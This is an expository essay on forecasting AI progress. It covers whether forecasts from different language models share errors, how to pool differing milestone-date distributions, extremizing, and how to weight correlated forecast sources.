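Models that share an input can also reveal mistakes in how forecasters interpret it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits AI's feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor produces more research, and more research produces better AI. If progress has sped up without more computing power, at least one stage must be stronger than Davidson had thought. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speedup should conclude that the same research effort now improves AI by more. METR's guess of 80% therefore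 affects which stage a forecaster revises, but doesn't determine whether progress has become faster.

When Lifland and colleagues required the AI Futures Model to match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November, its forecast moved later. Growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months is slower than the model usually showed when it had to match only the November figure. Even without the May condition, the filtered model and the research-taste method give dates several months apart with the same METR estimate. The filtered model usually assumes that AI already has better research taste, and it includes further automation. Forecasters can investigate both differences without waiting for a superhuman researcher to arrive.

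## Do forecasts from different language models add information?

The builders of an explicit model write down its assumptions, so anyone can check which ones it shares with other models. But a language model picks up its assumptions from an enormous amount of training text, and nobody can list them. To find out whether two language models make the same mistakes, researchers have to ask both the same questions and compare their errors.

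### How a language model makes a forecast

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method of forecasting with a language model. Researchers ask a question, such as whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight before June 2024. The model writes search queries, and a search tool returns news articles published before the date of the question. The model then reasons about the most relevant articles and gives a probability. Without search, it has to rely on what it learned from its training text, which stops at a cut-off date.

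Most tests use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Several things could lead different language models to make the same errors. Companies train them on large parts of the same public internet, including the same reporting and popular misconceptions. Companies also tune their models in similar ways, which may teach them similar habits, such as staying too close to 50%. Models that search the web may also find the same articles. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had models from seven companies forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. With web search, the models' explanations mentioned betting markets or odds 60 percentage points more often than without it, and recent form 68 points more often. If two models follow the same bookmakers,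 the second forecast adds little information.

The first well-known test suggested that such overlap might not matter much. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions, without adding a news-search system of their own. They could not statistically distinguish its accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people in a forecasting tournament. But 31 questions are enough to detect only a large difference, and matching a crowd doesn't show that the models' errors were independent.

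### Asking one model many times

A language model gives somewhat different answers to the same question each time, partly because it picks its words with some randomness and partly because it may search for different things. Averaging repeated answers can cancel only these differences, because the answers all share the same training.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured the effect of averaging repeated forecasts from a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the mean of ten had 0.1140. The median and the trimmed mean did about equally well. Averaging ten equally good forecasts gives nine tenths of the possible gain, so even a thousand runs would have left a score of about 0.1135, or 96% of the original error. Some of that error is unavoidable, because even a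 perfect forecaster can't predict chance events such as coin tosses.

Alur and colleagues also tried having a language model read the ten forecasts and settle on one number. The score worsened to 0.1168 because the model gave too much weight to unusual opinions. When it could instead run new searches on the points where the forecasts disagreed, the score improved to 0.1125. Discussion among people estimating software effort also helped most when it brought in missing information. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, discussion has improved forecasts among different models, but not among copies of one model.

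### How closely do different models err together?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
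|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs of similar accuracy, by 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when different companies had made them, which is a concern for anyone who wants to average only the best models. But the models were answering exam questions, and an agreement rate is not an error correlation, so we can't turn 60% into an effective number of sources.

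*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports error correlations that do fit the formula. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 settled questions from Metaculus and calculated the error of each forecast by subtracting the outcome from the probability. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. With the average of 0.77, three models are worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent sources. Spiro's figure of 1.3 is the limit as more such models are added.

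Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, because Spiro asked them in 2025 about events from as early as 2019. Leaving out the 27% of questions that all three models answered correctly with suspiciously high confidence raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.78.

A larger problem is that forecasters' errors can be correlated even if they share no false beliefs. If an event has a 70% chance and two models both forecast 70%, both are 30 points too low if it happens and 70 points too high if it doesn't. Spiro compares the models' error correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people, but those people answered different questions, whose outcomes may have depended less on luck.

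The Metaculus crowd's Brier score of 0.084 gives a rough idea of how much of the correlation comes from luck. After removing their average biases, the three models' errors had a variance of about 0.16, of which any two models shared about 0.125. If we treat all of the crowd's error as unavoidable and subtract it from both figures, about 0.04 of the remaining 0.08 is shared. That is a correlation of about 0.5, which would make the three models worth about 1.5 independent sources. Some of the remaining correlation may come from news that the crowd could read and the models couldn't. With or without the subtraction, the three companies' models are worth far fewer than three independent forecasters.

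### How much does averaging different models help?

The gain from averaging has varied a lot between tests.

| Forecasts in the average | Error compared with the typical forecast | Error compared with the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of Alur and colleagues' system | 4% lower | Only one system |
| Seven companies' models, soccer matches | 1% lower | No clear difference |
| Fifteen models, 208 questions from Manifold | 22% lower | 3% lower |

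In the soccer test, the seven models gave nearly the same probabilities. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.94, though this doesn't measure the correlation between their errors. The best model was about as accurate as the bookmakers' closing odds, so there may have been few individual mistakes for averaging to cancel. Web search improved the forecasts about five times as much as averaging the seven models did.

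*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested the fifteen models on questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The models could not search for information, and five were small enough to run on a personal computer. Their forecasts were often badly wrong in different ways, so averaging could cancel much more error. But many of the events had happened before some models' cut-off dates, so those models may have learned the outcomes from their training data.

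On 94 questions settled after every model's cut-off, the simple average scored 0.313, which is worse than always answering 50%. Douven then used 160 earlier questions to learn how much weight to give each model. The weighted forecast scored 0.241, better than any single model but only slightly better than always answering 50%. The weights depended more on how unusual a model's errors were than on how accurate it was. Nine of the fifteen models got negative weights, which made use of their predictable mistakes by lowering the combined forecast when they gave a higher probability.

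Newer models with search can also benefit from being combined with different models. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used 113 Metaculus questions to find the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models. The best mix had two forecasts from a model specially trained to forecast and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, since the other could largely replace it. The researchers chose the mix on the same questions they used to score it, so its advantage may be smaller on new ones.

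### Twenty models and the best one

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found almost no benefit from combining forecasts from different language models. They took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had each model predict which project in each pair would raise more. This gave a full ranking from each model, and they later measured how well it correlated with the money raised. A perfect ranking would have a correlation of 1, and guessing would average 0.

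The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, and the average model scored about 0.51. An ensemble of the top three scored about 0.69, and larger ensembles, including one of all twenty models, also scored below 0.74. Only one pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini, beat the best model, at 0.77, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

The ensemble of three consisted of that pair plus GPT-5. Most versions of GPT-5 ranked the projects very similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97, so adding the third model mostly meant counting nearly the same ranking twice. The smallest version, GPT-5 Nano, agreed much less with the others, but it was also much less accurate, so its disagreement was probably mostly noise.

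Nobody knew in advance that Gemini 2.5 Pro would come first, and the more models there are, the luckier the winner is likely to be. For example, if twenty models all had a true ability of 0.50 and luck typically moved each score by 0.10, independently of the others, the best would score about 0.69 on average. An ensemble that scored 0.65 would lose to this winner but would be a better choice for the next set of projects.

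The models in the tournament differed in ability, so luck explains only part of the gap. When the researchers repeated the test with 26 new projects, the models' rankings in the two tests had a correlation of 0.54. Past results therefore helped somewhat in choosing a model, as they did with software professionals, but were far from a guarantee. A fairer test would pick the best model from the first set of projects and compare it with an ensemble on the second.

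### Adding people or market prices

Prediction markets may be a better source of new information than another language model, because their traders follow the news and react to each other. In Douven's study, the average of the fifteen models had twice the error of the market price on the date of the latest training cut-off. Alur and colleagues' system, which can search the news, came much closer to the market's accuracy on 1,610 questions drawn from 322 heavily traded markets.

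| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language-model system | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| Two thirds market price, one third system | 0.106 |

The system was less accurate than the market, but adding its forecasts to the market's still improved accuracy, so it had some information that the price did not reflect. On a smaller set of 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.075, the market 0.097, and the combination 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone. The system also matched superforecasters on the 498 ForecastBench questions, scoring 0.108 against their median of 0.111.

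Results for combining models with people are mixed. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a test in which people and versions of the older model Llama 2 predicted the results of neuroscience studies. Adding a person to a team of models always helped if the more confident members got more weight, but not always if confidence was ignored. The models agreed more with each other than with the people, so a person could contribute something different. In the Kickstarter tournament, however, combining the best human expert with the best model gave 0.67, below the model's 0.74. The expert alone had reached only 0.45, too far below the model for the differences in their errors to compensate.

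People's forecasts will also become less useful as a second opinion if people start copying language models. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the forecasts the models would have made, but no more than expected from both moving toward the truth. The test could easily have missed a small effect.

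### Why language models may lag behind AI progress together

These tests mostly concern politics, business and sports. Alur and colleagues included markets on AI and technology, but their overall scores combine these with markets on politics and economics. The tests therefore don't show whether language models forecast AI progress well, or whether different models make the same errors when forecasting it.

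Training cut-offs are a reason to expect different models to share an error. Douven tested models on questions settled as late as March 2026. They included GPT-5.4, with a cut-off of about September 2024, Gemini Pro, with a cut-off of January 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, with a cut-off of August 2025. By March 2026, the 50% time horizon had reached about 12 hours. If it had been doubling every four months, it would have been about half an hour at GPT-5.4's cut-off, one hour at Gemini Pro's and three and a half hours at Claude Opus 4.6's. A model that took the last figure it knew as the current one would start far too low. The three starting points would differ, but all would be too low, so averaging them couldn't correct the error.

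A model given today's date can extend the trend to the present, but this works only if the pace has stayed the same. Suppose the horizon had been doubling every seven months until January 2025 and every four months since. A model with a January 2025 cut-off would forecast two doublings by March 2026, from one hour to about four, and miss the rise to 12. Other models with similar cut-offs would make much the same error, as would people whose information was equally out of date.

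Search can fix most of this. On 64 live markets, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it (lower is better). But models that look up the latest time horizon will all find METR's figures, so any error in those figures will affect all their forecasts, as well as those of human forecasters who use the same figures.

It's also uncertain whether language models expect too little progress. On the few technology questions in Spiro's study, the three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by an average of 25 percentage points. Metaculus forecasters made an error of almost the same size on the technology questions settled before ChatGPT. But there were only about two dozen of these questions, and a "yes" didn't necessarily mean faster progress in AI.

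## How should differing milestone forecasts be pooled?

An effort estimate is often a single number, so averaging several is simple. But a milestone forecast is usually a distribution, with one probability that the milestone arrives by 2030, a higher one by 2040, and so on. There are several ways to average distributions, and they can give dates years apart.

Suppose forecaster A gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, 70% by 2030 and 95% by 2040. Forecaster B gives it 8% by 2030, 35% by 2040 and 55% by 2050. If B's probability rises steadily between 2040 and 2050, it reaches 50% in mid-2047.

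### Four kinds of average

In the formulas below, n is the number of forecasters and pᵢ(t) is forecaster i's probability that the milestone arrives by date t.

- **Average of probabilities:** P(t) = [p₁(t) + … + pₙ(t)]/n. For 2030, A's 70% and B's 8% average 39%.
- **Geometric mean of odds:** Turn each probability into odds, oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). Multiply the odds, take the nth root to get O, and turn the result back into a probability, P = O/(1 + O). For 2030, A's odds are 2.33 and B's are 0.087. The square root of their product is 0.45, which is a probability of 31%. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, call this the logarithmic opinion pool, because it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds.
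- **Average of dates:** Choose a percentile u, find the date qᵢ(u) when each forecaster's probability reaches it, and average the dates: Q(u) = [q₁(u) + … + qₙ(u)]/n. The two median dates average about 2038.
- **Median across forecasters:** For each date, take the middle one of the probabilities p₁(t) to pₙ(t). This needs at least three forecasters to differ from an average. If forecaster C gives 30% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, the median of the three is C's forecast on both dates.

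The table compares the results for A and B alone.

| Forecast | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2040 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 95% | 2028 |
| B | 8% | 35% | 2047 |
| Average of probabilities | 39% | 65% | 2034 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 31% | 76% | 2034 |
| Average of dates | Unknown | Over 55% | 2038 |

The geometric mean of odds is pulled toward the more certain forecaster. For 2030 that is B, whose 8% is further from 50% than A's 70%, and for 2040 it is A. The pooled probability therefore rises faster between those years than the average of probabilities, making the forecast narrower. The two rules give the same median date here only because there are two equally weighted forecasters.

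Averaging dates leaves a gap in the table because A didn't say when the chance would reach 8% and B didn't say when it would reach 70%. The problem is worse if a forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive, because someone who gives that a 20% chance has no date at which the chance of arrival reaches 90%. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey avoided this by asking for dates on the assumption that the milestone arrives this century. Since the median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true, the panel's median date of 2050 marks an overall chance of only about 40%. Anyone who pools these dates with other forecasts has to convert them first.

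### When the pool describes nobody's view

A thinks there is a 90% chance that the milestone will have arrived by 2038, and B thinks there is a 30% chance. Neither thinks it will probably arrive around that year. A government that prepares for 2038 will be about ten years late if A's median is right and about ten years early if B's is.

Taking the median across forecasters doesn't solve this. If 51 people on a panel of 100 agree with A (2028) and 49 agree with B (2047), the median is 2028. If two people then switch from A to B, the median jumps to 2047, although the other 98 haven't changed their minds.

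Averaging the probabilities at least keeps both views in the distribution, and it lets forecasters update the weight on each view as evidence arrives. Suppose A and B start with equal weight, and A gives a 30% chance that the milestone won't arrive by 2030, while B gives 92%. If it hasn't arrived by then, A's weight falls to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.92), or about 25%. If it has, A's weight rises to about 90%. Either way, the combined forecast moves toward one of the two views, so a single date halfway between them is a poor summary of what to expect.

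Reporting two scenarios is better when forecasts fall into two clusters and the forecasters can name the assumption that divides them. For example, one group may expect AI to speed up its own development, while the other expects experiments to keep limiting the pace of research. A report could give each scenario's dates and weight, along with the evidence that would favor it. The pooled probability is still useful for decisions that depend only on the chance of reaching the milestone by a certain date, such as pricing a bet on 2030. But if forecasts are spread fairly evenly around one central date, reporting two scenarios would wrongly suggest that the forecasters are divided into two groups.

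### Averaging probabilities or odds?

Epoch AI used both rules in its collection of ten forecasts, described earlier. It averaged probabilities across its five models because each model starts from different assumptions. If exactly one set of assumptions is right, the overall probability is the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by the chance that each model's assumptions hold. Epoch AI used the geometric mean of odds for the five forecasts by people and groups, reasoning that these forecasters had already considered everything they knew.

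*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against the geometric mean of odds when nobody knows whom to trust. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and the average gives 5.5%. If each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right, the correct probability is 5.5%.

The case for the geometric mean is that averaging largely ignores how extreme a low forecast is. Adamczewski points out that if two experts say 1% and 10%, and the first changes to 0.1%, the average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This larger drop improves the pooled forecast if the expert has good evidence for 0.1%, but makes it worse if the expert is just overconfident. A single forecast of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%, unless another expert says 100%, which leaves the result undefined.

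The order of pooling and updating also matters when probabilities are averaged, but not when the geometric mean is used. Suppose a discovery doubles everyone's odds for 2030. Pooling A and B with the geometric mean gives 47% in either order. Averaging their probabilities gives 56% if the odds are doubled after pooling and 49% if they are doubled before. The results differ because the discovery also makes A more credible than B, and averaging with equal weights after the update ignores this.

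### The same survey with a different pool

AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much such choices matter with real forecasts. Its organizers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the probabilities, separately for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation.

Adamczewski reanalyzed the same answers. He combined the two questions with equal weight, took the median across respondents, and used curves that passed exactly through each person's answers.

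| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, all tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Earlier method, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both questions combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The new curves made almost no difference to the pooled result. Combining the questions moved the 50% date to 2073, between the two old dates. Adamczewski argues that combining them is legitimate because both questions asked what would be feasible, not what businesses would adopt, and so should have received the same answer. But if respondents understood the questions differently, the combined date mixes forecasts of two different things. Adamczewski also checked seven papers that quoted either result and found that six quoted only the earlier date, the one for tasks.

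Pooling by the median made the combined forecast much narrower. The earlier method put 79 years between the 20% and 80% dates for tasks and almost 800 years for occupations. In the new analysis the gap is 55 years, although it covers both questions. When most people give a low probability for an early date and a few give a high one, the few raise the mean but not the median. For late dates, a skeptical minority lowers the mean. The median probability is therefore lower than the mean for early dates and higher for late ones, which brings the 20% and 80% dates closer together.

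That narrowness isn't evidence that the median is more accurate. Adamczewski had very low confidence that it was an improvement, and chose it partly because taking the median of the probabilities or of the dates gives the same curve. One alternative, the geometric mean of odds, was unusable without first changing respondents' answers, because so many of them gave probabilities of 0% or 100%. Another, averaging the dates, was unworkable because a few people had entered enormous numbers. For the number of years until a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000.

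For 2080 and 2100, the forecasts for occupations form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. A single pooled number is least informative about respondents' beliefs when they are split this way. Adamczewski recommends showing the range of the middle half of responses around the pooled curve. For 2048, that range runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. Earlier charts had a much narrower band, which showed only how precisely the survey had measured the mean, but readers could easily have mistaken it for the range of opinion.

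### Epoch AI's forecasts, pooled again

Epoch AI's pooled median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the people and groups, but it used a different pooling rule for each set. To show whether that explains the gap, the next table applies the same three rules to both sets, with equal weights.

| Rule | Models, by 2050 | Models, by 2100 | People and groups, by 2050 | People and groups, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
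| Average of probabilities | 20% | 44% | 53% | 82% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 16% | 44% | 53% | 86% |
| Median | 11% | 21% | 60% | 83% |

Under every pooling rule, the forecasts from people and groups put transformative or general AI much sooner than those from models, so the choice of rule is not the main reason for the gap. The rule makes little difference to the pooled forecast for people and groups, because they roughly agree, but it makes a large difference for the models. Two models give probabilities of 78% and 88% by 2100 and the other three give 15% to 21%, so the median falls in the lower cluster however high the other two are.

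Averaging the models' median dates would be even worse. One median is after the year 3000 and two others are after 2100, so the average must be later than 2263, even though averaging the models' probabilities gives a 44% chance by 2100.

The choice of weights can affect a pooled forecast more than the choice of pooling rule. Eight Epoch AI staff members each weighted the models by how much they trusted them, and their weights for the biological anchors model ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. Depending on whose weights are used, the average of the models' probabilities for 2050 ranges from 16% to 41%. A published pool should therefore include the separate forecasts, so that readers who trust different models can calculate their own pooled forecast.

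### Extremizing

Some researchers move a pooled probability further from the base rate, the probability someone would give without any evidence about the particular case. They call this extremizing. In terms of odds, the formula is:

extremized odds = base odds × (pooled odds/base odds)ᵈ

A value of d above 1 strengthens the forecast, and d = 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose events of some kind happen 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that triples the odds, so each gives 3 to 9, or 25%. Their average is also 25%. But someone who knew all three pieces would triple the odds three times and get 27 to 9, or 75%. Extremizing with d = 3 gives the same answer.

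If the three forecasters had all read the same piece of evidence, 25% would be the right answer, and extremizing to 75% would count that evidence three times. Forecasters' evidence usually overlaps in part, and Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar show that the best amount of extremizing depends on how much.

Extremizing also needs the right base rate. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* emphasizes that the pooled forecast should move away from the base rate, although people often describe extremizing as moving away from 50%. In the example, moving the 25% away from 50% with d = 3 would lower it to about 4%, even though the evidence supports 75%. The same paper describes cases where making the average less extreme may be better.

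A second reason for extremizing is that random mistakes push an average toward 50%, even when forecasters have the same evidence. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that this happens because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the evidence supports 98%, a careless forecaster can be far too low but only 2 points too high. The median avoids this effect, and trimming can also reduce it. In an example by Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, 95 people say 99% and five say 50%, which gives a mean of 96.5% and a trimmed mean of 99%.

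Extremizing has worked well on short-term political questions. INSEAD Knowledge's *Making the Crowd Wiser* describes it as one of the main reasons the Good Judgment Project beat other university teams by 30% to 70% in a large American forecasting tournament. Satopää and colleagues analyzed that project's data with a method that extremizes more when forecasters seem to have separate information. The method did best overall, but when nearly all the forecasters came from one team and had shared what they knew, it did worse than a plain average of transformed probabilities.

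Forecasts of AI milestones are poor candidates for extremizing. Many forecasters rely on the same METR figures, so their agreement shouldn't make anyone much more confident. The project's researchers could use hundreds of settled questions to learn how far to extremize, but nobody has such a record for distant AI milestones. Nobody knows the base rate either. The average of A's and B's forecasts for 2030 is 39%. With d = 2, extremizing lowers it to 29% if the base rate is 50% and raises it to 79% if the base rate is 10%.

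INSEAD Knowledge also describes an alternative in which all the forecasters get the same folder of evidence before they forecast, and their forecasts are then averaged. A consumer-electronics company that did this, and gave more weight to departments with better records, raised its forecasting accuracy from 58% to 85%. The method relies on people understanding evidence from outside their own field, and on somebody checking what goes into the folder.

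### How wide should the pooled range be?

The choice of pooling rule also affects how uncertain the pooled forecast looks, which matters because people's own ranges are often too narrow. Jørgensen reports that software professionals' 90% ranges contain the actual value only 60–70% of the time, and some results are much worse. *Better Sure than Safe?*, by Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, examined 49 activities in three industrial projects. Estimators gave minimum and maximum hours that they thought the work was very unlikely to fall outside, but only 21%, 33% and 44% of the ranges in the three projects contained the actual hours. In one project, the ranges were on average about a third as wide as the estimate, and would have had to be three times as wide as the estimate to contain 90% of the outcomes.

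Averaging probabilities widens the pool when forecasters disagree. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, gives the formula:

variance of the pool = average variance of the forecasts + variance of their means

If forecasters average dates at each percentile instead, the variance of the pooled forecast can't exceed the average variance of the individual forecasts, however far apart those forecasts are.

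Suppose two experts have bell-shaped forecasts with a standard deviation of 5 years, one centered on 2040 and the other on 2060. Averaging their probabilities gives a variance of 25 + 100, or a standard deviation of about 11 years, and a 90% range from 2034 to 2066. Averaging their dates gives a bell curve centered on 2050 with a standard deviation of 5 years, and a 90% range from 2042 to 2058. In that second forecast, the milestone has a 31% chance of arriving between 2048 and 2052, though each expert puts the chance at only 5%. Averaging dates would produce the same curve if the experts' forecasts were centered on 2049 and 2051.

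Cooke compared the two rules in 49 studies, in which 530 experts estimated quantities from their own fields whose true values were known. The stated probabilities failed a statistical test of accuracy in 28 studies when Cooke averaged values at each percentile, but in only two when he averaged probabilities. Averaging medians also gave worse central estimates, with a typical error (geometric mean) of 63% of the true value, compared with 43% when he averaged probabilities.

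*Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) studied economists' forecasts of growth and inflation and reached the opposite conclusion. Averaging the values at each percentile did better than averaging probabilities, even when the average of probabilities was already overconfident. One possible reason is that economists' forecasts for the same economy tend to be fairly close together, while some of Cooke's experts gave ranges that didn't overlap at all. Forecasts of distant AI milestones look more like those in Cooke's studies, which favors averaging probabilities. For questions settled within a year, the AI Digest's readers gave 80% ranges that contained 77% of the outcomes, so widening those ranges much could make the pool underconfident.

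Taylor and Meng note that trimming offers some control over the width of the pooled forecast. Leaving out the earliest and latest forecasts narrows it, and leaving out the middle ones widens it. But the forecasts alone are not enough to determine which adjustment is needed.

Jørgensen and Moløkken's *Combination of Software Development Effort Prediction Intervals* shows what happens to pooled ranges when everyone errs in the same direction. It uses the 90% ranges from the experiment with twenty web professionals, whose project took about 2,400 hours. It compares three ways of pooling each group's ranges: averaging the minimums and the maximums, taking the lowest minimum and the highest maximum, and letting the group agree on a range.

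| Group | Averaged range (hours) | Lowest to highest (hours) | Range agreed in discussion (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 833–1,523 | 660–2,000 | 900–1,500 |
| B | 953–2,123 | 400–4,000 | 1,200–2,500 |
| C | 672–1,166 | 110–2,300 | 1,300–1,900 |
| D | 585–873 | 440–1,100 | 1,205–1,473 |
| E | 916–1,923 | 720–3,429 | 1,126–3,377 |

Only two of the twenty individual ranges contained the actual hours, and none of the five averaged ranges did. The other two methods each produced ranges that contained the actual hours for groups B and E. Discussion produced narrower ranges, most clearly in group B, where the agreed range covered 1,300 hours instead of 3,600. Relative to the groups' estimates, the agreed ranges were about as wide as the averaged ones. They contained the actual hours more often mainly because discussion moved them upward.

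Taking the lowest minimum and the highest maximum worked in groups B and E because each had a client manager whose own range was wide enough. This method can't cover an outcome that every member has ruled out. Group C's widest range was 110 to 2,300 hours, and its maximum was still about 100 hours too low.

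## Can forecasters reduce or correct the errors they share?

If every forecast in a pool is too late, their average will also be too late. To reduce this error, forecasters can look for sources that err in the other direction, weight sources by their past errors, adjust the pooled forecast for its past errors, or try to estimate how much of the group's knowledge is shared.

### Looking for errors in opposite directions

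Pooling tends to work better when the sources differ. Armstrong describes a study of earnings forecasts for 96 companies. Compared with the typical forecast, averaging two sets of analysts' forecasts lowered the error by 0.6%, averaging two extrapolations lowered it by 2.1%, and averaging an analyst's forecast with an extrapolation lowered it by 5.2%. In Batchelor and Dua's study, economists also gained more from pooling when they started from different economic assumptions.

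In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) noted that two forecasts can differ because one uses information the other ignores, or because they assume different relationships between the same variables. They warned that combining forecasts that differ in the second way doesn't necessarily improve on the better one. Two timeline models that fit different curves to METR's time horizons differ only in this second way.

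Pooling cautious AI forecasters with bold ones might cancel out their errors, since the *AI 2027* scenario expected too much progress overall and most panels expected too little. The table shows whether the errors cancel on the measures where the scenario can be compared with another group.

| Measure | Other group's error | Error of *AI 2027* | Opposite directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), 2025 | AI Digest readers: 7 points too high | 10.5 points too high | No |
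| AI companies' revenue, 2025 | AI Digest readers: 47% too low | About 10% too low | No |
| Public concern about AI | AI Digest readers: about three times too high | Too high | No |
| AI companies' revenue, 2026 | Superforecasters: at least 10% too low | About 42% too low | No |
| 80% time horizon | Expert panel: probably too low | Too high or slightly too low, depending on the curve | Unclear |

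The comparisons are rough because the forecasts covered different dates and sets of companies, but the two sources erred in the same direction on all four measures with a clear answer. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. Averaging that forecast with the superforecasters' could not have corrected either one.

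The time horizon is the only possible case of bracketing, and it counts only if *AI 2027* is judged by its published graph, which Lifland and Kokotajlo say contained an error.

The AI Digest's readers and the scenario's authors may share errors because they are too similar. Epoch AI describes the survey as a way to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". But less similar groups have also made similar errors. The readers gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts also greatly underestimated how much AI could help people with biology.

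A group's forecasts can also be too high on one measure and too low on another. Todd forecast $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which may turn out too high, but his forecasts of test scores for the same date were far too low. Anyone who adds a bold group to balance a cautious one has to guess that the bold group will be too bold on that question.

### Weighting sources by error and correlation

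Bates and Granger also worked out how much weight each of two unbiased sources should get. Suppose their typical errors are s₁ and s₂, their error correlation is r, and the first source gets a weight of w. The second gets 1 − w, and the pool has this error variance:

w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)rs₁s₂

*Combination of Forecasts* sets the derivative with respect to w to zero, which gives the weight with the smallest variance:

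best w = (s₂² − rs₁s₂)/(s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂)

The table shows the results for typical errors of 1 and 1.5. The better source alone has an error variance of 1.00.

| Error correlation | Best weights | Variance with the best weights | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| 0.67 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 and −0.24 | 0.95 | 1.41 |

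With a correlation of 0.8, an equal average is much worse than the better source alone, and the worse source should get a negative weight. If the better source gives 2035 and the worse one 2040, the best combined date is a little over a year before 2035. The sources share most of their errors and the worse one errs by more, so when it gives the later date, both are probably too late. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that both weights are positive only if the correlation is below the smaller typical error divided by the larger, here 0.67.

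In practice, forecasters have to estimate s₁, s₂ and r from past errors, and the weights they get often do worse than equal ones. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes it to error in weights estimated from limited data. Claeskens and colleagues show that uncertainty about the weights adds to the variance of the pool, and that this can do more harm than the better weights do good.

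When two sources are similar, it can take many past cases to estimate weights that do as well as equal ones. Suppose the sources' typical errors are 1 and 1.1, with a correlation of 0.6. The best weights, 0.62 and 0.38, give the combined error a variance of 0.87, while equal weights give 0.88. If the errors follow a bell curve and someone estimates the weights by regression from ten past cases, the expected variance is 0.98. It takes just over 70 cases for the estimated weights to match equal ones.

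Estimated weights need fewer cases to beat equal weights when the sources differ greatly in accuracy. With typical errors of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, estimated weights beat equal weights after about five cases. But they need about 23 cases to beat the better source alone if the forecaster already knows which source is better.

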